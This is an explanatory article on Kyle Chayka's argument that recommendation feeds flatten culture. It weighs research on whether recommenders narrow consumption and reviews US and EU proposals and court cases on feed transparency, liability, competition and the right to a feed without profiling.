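# Kyle Chayka on regulating recommendation algorithms and user control over feeds

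## What does Chayka say recommendation feeds do to culture?

Kyle Chayka is a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, where he writes Infinite Scroll, a weekly column on technology and culture. In his book *Filterworld: How Algorithms Flattened Culture* (Doubleday, January 2024), he argues that automated recommendations have made culture more uniform and its audiences more passive. "Filterworld" is his name for the connected system of algorithmic feeds, from Instagram and TikTok to Spotify and the Netflix homepage. He proposes legal remedies and changes in personal habits, and their merits depend a good deal on whether he is right about what the feeds do to culture.

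A running theme of Chayka's book is "algorithmic anxiety", also the subject of his July 2022 essay for *The New Yorker*. On his website he defines it as the paranoia, fear and confusion that people feel when algorithms judge them wrongly, or far too accurately. He credits Shagun Jhaver, a scholar of social computing, with helping to define the phrase. Jhaver interviewed fifteen Airbnb hosts in 2018, and most of them worried about where their listings appeared in search results, Chayka writes in a passage of the essay that Belshaw reproduces in *Algorithmic Anxiety*.

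### How a feed puts posts in order

Early social media mostly offered a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In Fresh Air's *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), a radio interview with Chayka, the host Tonya Mosley dated the shift from chronological feeds to recommendation to around 2015 and 2016. Chayka agreed, and said that most feeds had switched over the past decade.

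A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will respond to and selects or orders content accordingly. Companies keep their formulas secret, but Chayka explained the general method in On the Media's *Micah Speaks To Kyle Chayka About The Filter World* using the example of Ringo, a 1990s music service. Ringo asked users to list bands they liked and compared the lists. When two people had similar tastes, it recommended to one the bands that only the other had named. Current platforms make the same kind of comparison with data that people supply without noticing, such as the seconds they spend on a video. Measurable reactions like clicks, likes, shares and viewing time are usually called engagement. Chayka points out that the system measures attention but not quality.

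In this invented example, Ana follows four accounts, and each has posted once today. The platform has found the 50 users whose viewing histories are most like hers, and it estimates the chance that she will like a post as the share of those users who liked it.

| Post | Posted | Likes from all users | Likes from the 50 similar users | Predicted interest for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's concert notice | 10 minutes ago | 15 | 10 | 20% |
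| News report | 1 hour ago | 900 | 5 | 10% |
| Essay on jazz | 3 hours ago | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| Shower-tiling video | 5 hours ago | 300 | 30 | 60% |

- **By time:** concert notice, news report, essay, tiling video.
- **By general popularity:** news report, tiling video, essay, concert notice.
- **By predicted interest:** tiling video, essay, concert notice, news report.

Another user who follows the same four accounts would get the same order by time and the same order by popularity, because neither method uses information about the reader. Ordering by predicted interest requires profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer someone's interests or predict their behaviour. A feed without profiling can be chronological or ranked by popularity, and one of these puts the friend's concert notice first while the other puts it last.

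Real systems combine many more signals than this, bring in posts from accounts Ana does not follow, and learn from what she does next. The tiling video comes from Chayka, who describes someone lingering over one such clip, forgetting about it, and continuing to get more.

### From ranking to flattening

Chayka argues that anyone can now publish without first persuading an editor or a record executive, but a work has to collect likes, saves and streams to reach an audience, so creators adapt their work to get them. On Fresh Air, he described musicians who put a catchy hook right at the beginning of a song, or pack every sound they can into the ten seconds or so of a viral TikTok clip. He thinks television has changed in a similar way, with one-liners and reactions that viewers can easily cut out and share. In unSILOed Podcast's *The Quest for Authenticity in an Algorithm-Driven World* (2026),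 he said he believes Spotify's 30-second stream metric has affected the length of songs. These examples illustrate the incentive but don't establish how many songs changed because of it.

Audiences, meanwhile, choose less. A feed designed for engagement tends to offer what people won't click away from, which for Chayka means things they will tolerate and not find too surprising. He told On the Media that if a listener puts on an album on Spotify and lets it run, within a few songs the service usually plays something the listener already hears constantly. He contrasts this with discovering John Coltrane's full version of "My Favorite Things" on local radio while driving around at night in high school. According to MPR News' *In 'Filterworld,' only you can save yourself from bad taste* (2024), he doubts that Spotify would suggest the track, because it is so long.

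Chayka uses Netflix to argue that viewers' choices are less free than they look. Netflix shows different viewers different thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a film or show. Chayka told Fresh Air about an academic who opened several new accounts and watched only romantic comedies on one, only sports documentaries on another and only thrillers on a third, and followed no pattern on a fourth. Netflix then tailored the thumbnails to each account, even for titles outside its category. A sports fan might see the one sports scene from a romantic comedy, and a romance fan might see a frame from a thriller in which two characters seem about to kiss. The study is probably that of Niko Pajkovic, who reverse engineered the Netflix recommender and found its logic "circular" and "economic". Chayka also cites a 2018 controversy in which Netflix promoted *Love Actually* to some viewers with images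 of Chiwetel Ejiofor, a Black actor with only a minor part in the film. He calls these practices "corrupt personalization", an academic term for the appearance of personalisation without the reality.

A few test accounts are enough to show that Netflix gives different users different pictures for the same titles, and it is fair to call this manipulative. It is weaker evidence that feeds flatten culture, because the pictures varied between accounts and Chayka does not say whether they changed what anybody watched.

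When creators adapt to feeds and audiences are passive, Chayka expects the result to be what he calls flatness. The Spectator's *Have we all become slaves to algorithms* quotes his definition: "By flatness I mean homogenisation, but also a reduction into simplicity". His main illustration is the generic coffee shop. As a travelling magazine writer in the mid-2010s, he would search Yelp or Google Maps for a "hipster coffee shop" in Tokyo, Los Angeles, Copenhagen or Berlin, and each time find one with white subway tiles, reclaimed wood and a fiddle-leaf fig. No parent company had told the owners to decorate this way. In the 2026 interview with unSILOed Podcast, he said platforms encourage people to behave in similar ways to get an audience, and so to "homogenize themselves", though they do not dictate exactly what content looks like.

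Chayka also sees benefits. When Mosley said that her feed had connected her with other plant lovers, he answered that algorithms are "essentially an ambivalent force". They help people find each other and discover works, but they flatten culture when people rely on them too much. As an example of the benefits, he cites city pop, a Japanese genre of the 1970s and 1980s that few people in Japan listened to afterwards. Some record DJs revived it in the 2000s, and YouTube's recommendations then brought it to a large American audience before record executives or radio stations could do anything with it.

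### Objections to the diagnosis

The journalist Max Read, reviewing the book in his newsletter, could not separate the effects of algorithms from those of globalisation, paid marketing and ordinary changes of style. Chayka links Iceland's tourism boom after 2010 partly to Instagram, though he grants that Icelanders cultivated it deliberately. Read replies that in 2010 Iceland also created a public-private marketing body, Promote Iceland, which launched with a social-media campaign, and that Icelandair had been selling cheap stopovers since the 1960s. He finds nothing in the book to show whether, with the same marketing but no Instagram, fewer people would have gone. There is a rival explanation for the coffee shops too, since several owners told Chayka that their designs came partly from tight budgets and the disused industrial spaces they had moved into. Read also doubts that habits like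 these are widespread enough to represent culture at large. Iceland receives about 2 million international tourists a year, whereas France had 90 million in 2019.

*Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, is harsher. The reviewer says that Chayka argues by anecdote and offers "vanishingly little evidence", and repeatedly asks "compared to what?" The past might mean the early internet or three television networks and one local newspaper, and the judgment of the present depends on which is chosen. The reviewer also points out that Chayka laments both the loss of a shared monoculture and the rise of a new homogeneity. These complaints are less contradictory than they sound, because people can watch different things that all follow the same recipe, which seems to be roughly what Chayka has in mind. But this makes his thesis harder to test,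 because counting how many titles people watch doesn't show whether the titles resemble each other.

The political scientist Kevin Munger, writing on the group blog Crooked Timber, argues that Chayka credits the platforms with too much power. He says "The Algorithm" is the answer that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Susan Wojcicki, who ran YouTube, would want critics to give. It implies that their companies can steer culture and brainwash their users, which is what advertisers hope to pay for. This objection is strongest against Chayka's claim that recommendations induce "a kind of hypnosis". It is much weaker against his account of creators, because a musician who believes that the feed rewards early hooks will write early hooks, whether or not the feed greatly influences listeners.

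Chayka has addressed some of these points in interviews. Asked by On the Media about the danger of nostalgia, he said that the "old algorithms" were human gatekeepers, including DJs whom record labels might pay for airplay, and that he did not think the old system was inherently good. "Taste is never totally organic", he told unSILOed Podcast in 2026, since record executives and museum curators have always influenced what people see. He thought the anxiety was new, the fear of having lost control of what you like. This is a sensible answer to the charge of nostalgia, but it shifts his argument from flattening to anxiety. People could feel that anxiety whether or not culture had become more uniform, so evidence of it is not evidence of flattening. In a later conversation with Pini, in *How algorithms flattened culture*, he moved closer to Munger's view, saying that people would not go along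 with the feed if they did not want it on some level. He added that the era of massive platforms that billions of people used at once "has disintegrated".

### Do recommender systems narrow what people consume?

The largest recent test comes from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other received every improvement that Netflix released during the period. To measure concentration the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each title's share of all plays and adds up the results:

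$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

If everybody watched a single title the index would be 1, and if plays were spread evenly over 100 titles it would be 0.01.

With the newer recommender, the index fell by 5.7% for the titles that Netflix recommended and by 1.2% for the titles that people played. Plays moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards the middle of the range, while the less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles. Aridor and colleagues suggest this happened because a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data to match a person with anything else, and a better one does so less often. This goes against the idea that more accurate prediction must push everyone towards the same few things. The effects are small, though, and all the authors worked for Netflix during the project. The experiment also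 compares a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it doesn't show what Netflix viewers would watch without a recommender.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the Reason reviewer's question. It uses a statistical model of viewing choices, built from the records of two million US Netflix users and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles, to estimate the effects of other ways of ranking. Ranking by general popularity, as in the second ordering of Ana's posts, would cut engagement by 12% and make people's viewing considerably less diverse. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and add almost nothing to diversity. These are a model's estimates, again from authors with ties to the company, but they suggest that replacing personalisation with popularity rankings can concentrate attention.

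Both Netflix papers count titles, and neither tests whether the films themselves grew more alike, which is the kind of change the song hooks and coffee shops are supposed to illustrate. Netflix could spread its viewers over more films even as those films became more similar.

Sixty days is also a short time to observe a feedback loop. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of one, starting from real records of Amazon purchases (1,021 users) and of listening on the music site Last.fm (366 users). They tested eight recommender algorithms, retrained them monthly on the simulated choices, and varied how often the simulated users followed recommendations, from never to always. Concentration depended heavily on the algorithm and the market. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all items sell equally, towards 1, when a few items take all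 the sales. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the coefficient for Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. On Last.fm the changes were mild, and an older method, ItemKNN, sent listeners towards less popular artists.

Each person's consumption became less diverse over the two years, with every algorithm and in both markets, which gives some support to Chayka's worry about passive audiences. But Barlacchi and colleagues found much the same decline however often people followed the recommendations, and on Last.fm those who followed them more ended up with more varied listening. The model also draws 40% of the options for a user's independent choices from things the user has consumed before, so some of the narrowing probably comes from habits the researchers built into their simulated people.

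## What does he want from transparency, liability and competition law?

In "Regulating Filterworld", a chapter of his book, Chayka looks for laws that could reduce the feeds' influence on culture. Engineers, law professors and think tanks devised most of the American proposals he discusses, and he supports some more than others. New Public's *The algorithm doesn't care about your art*, a review of the book, notes that he highlights other experts' work on transparency and viral spread but is "most passionate" about user agency and curation. American courts have ruled on several of these questions since he wrote the chapter.

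### Explaining why a post appears

Chayka's example of transparency comes from Krishna Gade, an engineer who worked on Facebook's news feed when even Facebook's staff struggled to explain it. Gade later co-founded Fiddler, whose *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade* describes the models as "huge black boxes". The team could not have quickly told an executive why a particular ad had appeared. Gade built an internal debugging tool that showed why the system was promoting a post at that moment. He also led the team behind a version for users, "Why am I seeing this post?", according to NVIDIA's *AI Explains AI*. This version was a small link that opened a list of reasons.

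Chayka writes that the feature's logic was basic, since it gave even more exposure to whatever was already popular, but that it "at least made the feed seem more coherent".

Ana, the invented user whose feed put a tiling video first, might learn from such a link that she had watched similar clips and that people like her enjoyed this one. She could stop watching them or unfollow the account, but she could not make the platform put the jazz essay first, and if she disliked the explanation she would have few other platforms to move to. Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform law who was a lawyer at Google until 2015, writes in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that without more competitors, the choices such labels are supposed to inform "may not be so meaningful".

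Explaining how recommendations work would probably help more with algorithmic anxiety than with flattening. It could even add to flattening, because a musician who knows exactly which signals count can more easily write music to suit them.

### Letting researchers see the data

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, or PATA, grew out of Nate Persily's frustrations with Facebook. Persily, a law professor at Stanford, had helped to run Social Science One, a project to give academics access to the company's data. Chayka says it was always a struggle to get Facebook to cooperate, and he clearly sympathizes with Persily, writing that the company's lawyers "hid behind" users' privacy. Persily drafted a bill to compel cooperation and released it in October 2021, on the day Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents, testified to the Senate.

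Under the bill, researchers submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. If the agency approves a project, the platform must supply the data, subject to privacy safeguards. In the version Chayka describes, a company that refused would lose Section 230 protection and become liable for everything on its platform.

Congress has considered the idea several times without passing it. The latest version, U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), reached the Senate on 1 December 2025 and went to the Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no recorded votes. According to the sponsor's summary, in Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), the bill would also require platforms to publish real-time data about viral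 content and descriptions of their ranking algorithms. It would protect researchers from lawsuits when they automatically collect public posts and follow privacy rules. The summary does not mention loss of Section 230 protection as a penalty.

Meanwhile, researchers have lost access to platform data. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on Chayka's thesis, because the largest studies so far come from Netflix itself. PATA would let outsiders run comparable studies of Instagram or TikTok, but not of Netflix, because it covers only social media companies.

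The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes most feed regulation, but its *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* calls PATA "perhaps the most thoughtful" federal proposal of its type. The paper also cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic partner passed Facebook data on for political targeting, and raises the question of who would be liable if researchers let data leak. In *Platform Federalism* (2026), the law professor Artur Pericles Monteiro objects to the whole approach, arguing that reporting duties address how platforms govern but not who does the governing, so the companies keep their power. That seems right in Ana's case. Researchers might discover that her feed was narrowing her taste, but somebody else would still have to act on the finding.

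### Who answers for a recommendation?

American court rulings in the 1990s had the odd effect that an online service could lose its legal protection for users' posts by trying to filter them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which courts generally do not treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Someone libeled on Facebook can sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook.

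Chayka says more about what is wrong with platform liability than about how to fix it. He complains that platforms took over much of the work of newspapers, and most of their advertising, without taking on their responsibilities. Under Section 230, he writes, "no one is currently responsible for the effects of algorithmic recommendations". Yet he also says that repealing it "would not be a panacea", because it partly protects users' own speech and keeps platforms from being "sued into oblivion" over every stray insult.

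He followed the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* and found the justices' incomprehension "palpable". The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The justices debated whether an algorithm could be neutral, which Chayka thinks is impossible. In May 2023 the Court sent the case back without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations, because the family's claim appeared to fail on other grounds.

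A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It set aside the lower courts' judgments and asked for a fuller analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their standards to decide what a feed displays and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

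Within two months, a federal appeals court used this apparent victory for the companies against one of them. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to make themselves pass out, and she died attempting it. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for information that somebody else provides. In *Anderson v. TikTok* the court reasoned that if ranking is a platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody*, then a recommendation is the platform's own speech and falls outside the immunity. It let the mother's lawsuit over the recommendation proceed. Other courts have disagreed, including a federal judge in Oakland, as Bhagwat (2025) explains in *Some Ways Forward*, a chapter of a book that defends social media against most proposed regulation. Chayka's statement that nobody is responsible is therefore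 now too strong for the mid-Atlantic states, where *Anderson* applies, although a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove the rest of the case.

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid the question by suing over the apps' design. Bhagwat explains that Section 230 does not shield platforms from liability for harm that their own design features cause, so a case over Snapchat's "Speed Filter" could go ahead. School districts have used public nuisance, an old legal claim about harm to a community, to accuse the companies of addicting children. At least two of those suits got past early challenges based on Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to *Unfriended*, a note in the *Southern California Law Review*.

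The litigation over harm to young users has produced the largest practical result so far. Boutopoulou reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement, subject to court approval. Its measures for American teenagers include default time limits and restrictions on late-night use. These affect when and how long teenagers scroll, but not how the feed chooses what to show them. Some supporters of design claims prefer to keep ranking out of them. Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III* suggests asking whether a claim depends on specific harmful posts. If it does, the claim is about content, and Section 230 and the First Amendment probably bar it.

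### The free-speech objection

The R Street Institute argues in a heading that "Regulating Algorithms Means Regulating Speech." On this view, a feed resembles a front page, and a legislature should not rearrange either one. American law would not treat a rule more leniently because it only pushed a post down the feed and left it online. Keller cites *U.S. v. Playboy*, a Supreme Court decision about cable television, which held that laws burdening speech because of its content must pass the same test as laws banning it.

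The second part of the objection is that platforms afraid of lawsuits will remove lawful posts. A platform can't easily tell whether an accusation in a post is libellous, and it gains very little from any single post, so removing it is safer. There is good evidence for this. Copyright is an exception to Section 230, and platforms that receive a copyright complaint routinely take down material that infringes nothing. Keller describes how Ecuador's government used bogus copyright notices to make platforms remove critical journalism. In 2018 Congress made another exception, for sex trafficking, in a law known as FOSTA. Bhagwat says that platforms reacted by banning content even distantly related to sex work, which deprived consensual sex workers of safe places to find clients and share information. The law does not seem to have significantly affected trafficking.

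Platforms have reason to worry even about lawsuits they would win. Techdirt, a technology blog, argues that the main benefit of Section 230 is procedural, because it lets judges dismiss bad cases at the earliest and cheapest stage. California's legislature passed SB 771, which would have let people sue when a platform's algorithm delivered content that violated the state's civil rights laws, and would have presumed that the platform acted knowingly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after free-speech groups warned of mass removals of content.

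Supporters of liability have some good replies. Harvard's Ash Center points out that the First Amendment has never protected fraud, libel or incitement, and wants the law to hold amplifying algorithms accountable while protecting human expression. Newspapers have full editorial freedom and are still liable for libel, so a company that claims the same freedom might reasonably accept similar liability. But the comparison is weaker at the scale of a platform. YouTube told a court that it had removed over a billion comments in three months of 2020, and no newspaper has to vet nearly that many letters.

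In a footnote, the *Moody* majority also left open how to treat "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", meaning feeds that give people what they appear to want without applying any content standards of the company's own. This is close to Chayka's description of the typical feed, and the more accurate his account is, the weaker the companies' claim to be editors. But real feeds rank posts by both user behavior and company standards, and a court would have to separate the two.

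Another reply is to write narrower laws. The law professor Danielle Citron would remove immunity from sites that deliberately solicit or leave up stalking, harassment or intimate images posted without consent. Despite his doubts about regulation, Bhagwat thinks Congress should seriously consider this, but he objects to extending the approach to lawful speech. *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (Bhagwat 2025) discusses a 2021 bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar that would have removed immunity for health misinformation that algorithms promote. Bhagwat argues that Congress could repeal Section 230 altogether, but that if it could withdraw protection from whichever lawful opinions it disliked, platforms would have to suppress them. He also asks what anyone would sue for, since American law seldom makes even the original speaker pay damages for protected speech.

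That last question is harder for Chayka than for most critics of the platforms, because it isn't a legal wrong to recommend something bland, such as a song with an early hook or a café with white subway tiles. Liability might still deter companies from recommending a dangerous challenge to a child, which would be well worth having.

### Slowing down viral posts

A circuit breaker for social media would work like the automatic halt in trading on a stock exchange when prices fall sharply. If a post spread faster than a set rate, the platform would stop recommending it until moderators had had time to review it, but would leave it online. Chayka likes that nobody would have to decide in advance which kinds of content are good or bad. He also hopes that posts would stay "more firmly within their original contexts", as they did when media were less global.

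The New Public review overstates Keller's part in the idea by associating it with her "advocacy for limiting viral amplification". Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, proposed it first, as MPR News (2020) reported. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, then recommended it to platforms for coronavirus misinformation. Facebook was piloting a version by that summer, according to Goodman in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*. Critics told Fortune (2020) that Facebook's existing review process usually responded days later, after a false story had reached an enormous audience.

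Keller asked what would happen if a law required circuit breakers for every kind of content. She thought such a rule "might pass constitutional muster" because it would depend on how widely a message spreads, not on its content, like an ordinance against loudspeakers. But she calls herself "largely a skeptic" about regulating amplification, and finds privacy and competition law more promising.

She also describes the drawbacks. Breaking news spreads suddenly, so a cap would have held back the videos of the deaths of Philando Castile and George Floyd. Limiting each account's follower growth to 10% a day would suit people who already have millions of followers and hurt an unknown artist who had just found an audience. That side effect is awkward for Chayka, who wants unusual work to reach people.

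A law designed to stop sudden spikes in views would mostly miss flattening, which is gradual. For example, pausing promotion of any post that gained 100,000 views in an hour might help stop a false rumour about a medicine, if moderators then acted quickly. But none of the four posts in Ana's feed would come near that limit, so she would see them in the same order.

### Making Meta's services compete

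Chayka states his own view most clearly on competition. He told Fresh Air that if the law forced Meta to spin off Instagram or WhatsApp and they had to compete with each other, "then maybe users would have more agency". In the book he argues that people can't influence algorithmic feeds and can hardly escape them, because monopolisation has limited the alternatives.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued in 2020 to force such a break-up by reversing Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Bhagwat notes that both purchases had received almost no regulatory scrutiny, and supports applying antitrust law to platforms because it is old, general law and does not single out speech. But in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, and he found that it does not, because it competes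 with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The ruling also raises a doubt about Chayka's reasoning. Boasberg found that people spend most of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos, increasingly from accounts they do not follow, and that competition from TikTok directly led Meta to develop the algorithms that recommend these videos. Bhagwat likewise writes of Facebook's "panic over the rise of TikTok". In this case, competition gave users more of the kind of feed Chayka dislikes. An independent Instagram would still compete for people's time, and might well do so in the same way. Competition would help only if some new rivals offered a different sort of feed and enough people chose it.

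Another difficulty is that a social network is more useful when more people are on it, so the pieces of a divided Facebook might grow back together, as Keller warns. Chayka notes that Mastodon, open-source software with which people can run their own small social networks, has smaller audiences and makes interactions harder, but he presents these as trade-offs that "we may have to make". Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar are still pursuing competition legislation and have introduced another online platforms bill, which the industry opposes, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

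Keller prefers a different way of creating choice, often called middleware. The large platform would keep its network and its store of posts but would have to let other organisations build on them. Users could then have their feeds ranked by a church, a newspaper or the platform itself. Privacy is one of the hard parts, because a friend's posts might pass to a company the friend never chose. Monteiro doubts that a menu of options would be enough without some way for users to organise and decide things together. He points out that Section 230 made "user control" the policy of the United States, but the tools Congress expected never appeared. A few such tools are now appearing. R Street says the social network Bluesky lets people add software that changes what they see, so on such a service Ana could follow the same four accounts and pick a ranking that put the jazz essay first.

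## What does the European right to a feed without profiling give users?

People in the European Union can use the largest platforms without a personalised feed. In his January 2024 essay *Escape the algorithm*, Chayka wrote that the EU was doing "a much better job" of social media policy than the United States, and that its laws were forcing networks to let people change their recommendations "or opt out of them entirely". In the book, he recalls reading headlines about the new option, which Americans would not get. "I was jealous", he writes, comparing it to clean air that only EU residents could breathe.

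### The lesson of "accept all cookies"

The same chapter contains a good argument against relying on opt-outs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, requires companies to tell people in plain language how they use their personal data. People can ask for a copy, correct it, have it erased in some circumstances, or object to tracking. Chayka mentions the journalist Judith Duportail, who asked Tinder for her data in 2017 and received 800 pages, including more than 1,700 messages.

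Yet he finds the law disappointing, because one click on "accept all cookies" lets a website track people as much as before. He usually clicked it himself, partly out of laziness and partly because the accept button was often darker and more prominent than the refuse button. The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen told him that the GDPR's reliance on individual responsibility "isn't really effective". Leerssen described the EU's newer laws as "command and control regulations", in which the government tells the industry what to do instead of leaving the matter to users.

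That description fits much of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and pay for yearly audits, whatever their users click. But it doesn't fit the part that made Chayka jealous. That part requires platforms to offer a setting for a feed without profiling, and its effect depends on whether people use it. In one way this is weaker than a cookie banner, because the banner interrupts everybody, while users have to go looking for the feed setting.

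### What the law requires

Chayka writes that the DSA requires algorithmic feeds to be customisable, so that users can change the balance of variables at will or choose a feed that uses no personal data. He is roughly right about the choice of feed, but the law gives users no general right to adjust the variables.

Article 27, as adopted by the Council of the EU, mainly requires disclosure. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender systems, the reasons for their relative importance, and "any options" users have to influence them. If it offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the ranking happens. Article 27 does not oblige a platform to create any options. Chayka was probably working from the Commission's 2020 proposal, since the sentence he quotes about parameters differs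 slightly from the adopted one. Under that proposal, users should also have alternatives for those parameters.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide, for each recommender system, at least one option "which is not based on profiling", according to Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Online shops can qualify too. In September 2023 the EU's General Court refused to suspend the duty for Amazon, which was contesting its designation as a very large platform, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon’s obligation to offer recommender systems*. The right Chayka praises does not cover Netflix, one of his main examples, because the DSA's "online platforms" are services that distribute what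 their users supply.

If Ana, the invented user from earlier, lived in the EU, she could demand one feed that ignored everything the platform had inferred about her, but she couldn't demand more essays and fewer tiling videos.

Users also can't insist on seeing the newest posts first, because Article 38 doesn't mention time. On TikTok, users who switch off personalisation get videos that are popular in their region, Social Media Today reported. This could disappoint people who opt out to escape sameness, because popularity rankings make viewing less diverse, according to estimates from the Netflix model. The Finnish fund Sitra rated platforms' opt-out switches in *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*. It thought Snapchat's switch probably met the law's requirements but was "as bad an experience as possible", and it could find no proper switch on Pinterest.

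Chayka also discusses the Digital Markets Act, a companion law that bars the most powerful companies, or "gatekeepers", from combining personal data from their different services without consent and from favouring their own products in rankings. In April 2025 the Commission found Meta in breach of this law. Meta then agreed to let EU users choose, from January 2026, to share less data and see less personalised advertising, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads under DMA*. This choice does not cover the order of posts in users' feeds.

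### Finding the switch, and keeping it on

Meta announced an opt-out from profiled feeds when the rules took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but it was hard to find. *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, describes an unprofiled feed hidden behind a logo. People who found it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Meta returned them to the profiled feed when they closed the app.

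Bits of Freedom, a Dutch member of the campaign, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and later sued Meta in Amsterdam. On 2 October 2025 the district court gave Meta two weeks to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved to another section or closed the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's Android home page and in the Reels video sections of both services. It faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue". Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the Dutch election that October. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply.

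Meta won a delay until the end of December, after the election, and introduced the changes on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta would have reached the old maximum after only 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

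The victory came in urgent proceedings and has limits. Meta withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, but said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in a full case. The appeal judges thought the small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was a clear enough sign of a menu. They did not rule on the features that users lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint.

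Bits of Freedom tested Meta's compliance for months, and in August 2026 its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta finally seemed to be obeying all the orders. This was difficult to check because Meta often shows different versions of its apps to different people. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri warns that if it wins, these users may go back to the version that the rest of the EU has.

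EDRi (2026) raised the same problems in a complaint about YouTube. It asked for a directly accessible choice, recommendations without profiling on the landing page, and an end to nudges back to the company's preferred setting. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) would have platforms present the options equally and stop collecting data for profiling while the unprofiled option is on.

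The European Commission, the main enforcer against very large platforms, has been slower to act on the switch. By the end of July 2026 it had not officially interpreted "directly and easily accessible", according to Fabbri. Its proceedings have mainly concerned other harms. Cooper and Chapman, in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, mention a May 2024 case against Meta about recommender design and minors, and an October 2024 case about the shopping site Temu. In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook break the DSA through designs that encourage addictive use, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported. The features it objects to include highly personalised recommendations. If the finding becomes final, Meta may have to change the feed for everyone, including people who never open a settings menu. That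 would be much closer to the kind of regulation Leerssen had in mind.

It is unclear how many Europeans have switched. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for contractors to help it learn how often people use these options, and Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control the law gives them. More people may well like the option than use it. In a poll reported in The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*, 77% of Irish respondents wanted platforms to turn off behavioural profiling by default, so that users wouldn't have to do it themselves.

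### American teenagers, and tuning the algorithm

Two American states have gone further than the EU on defaults, though only for minors. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that require platforms to get a parent's consent before using a child's personal data to rank the child's feed. If the parent does nothing, the child gets a feed without profiling. NetChoice, the industry group that fought the Texas and Florida laws, also challenged California's, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it while the case continued.

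The companies themselves have given adults some control over their feeds. In 2025 TikTok introduced sliders for seeing more or less of broad topics such as sport or travel. That December Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it has inferred they like in Reels and lets them edit the list. These tools are closer to Chayka's idea of changing the variables at will than anything in Article 27. Ana could ask for less tiling and more jazz, and she would at least see which interests the platform had inferred.

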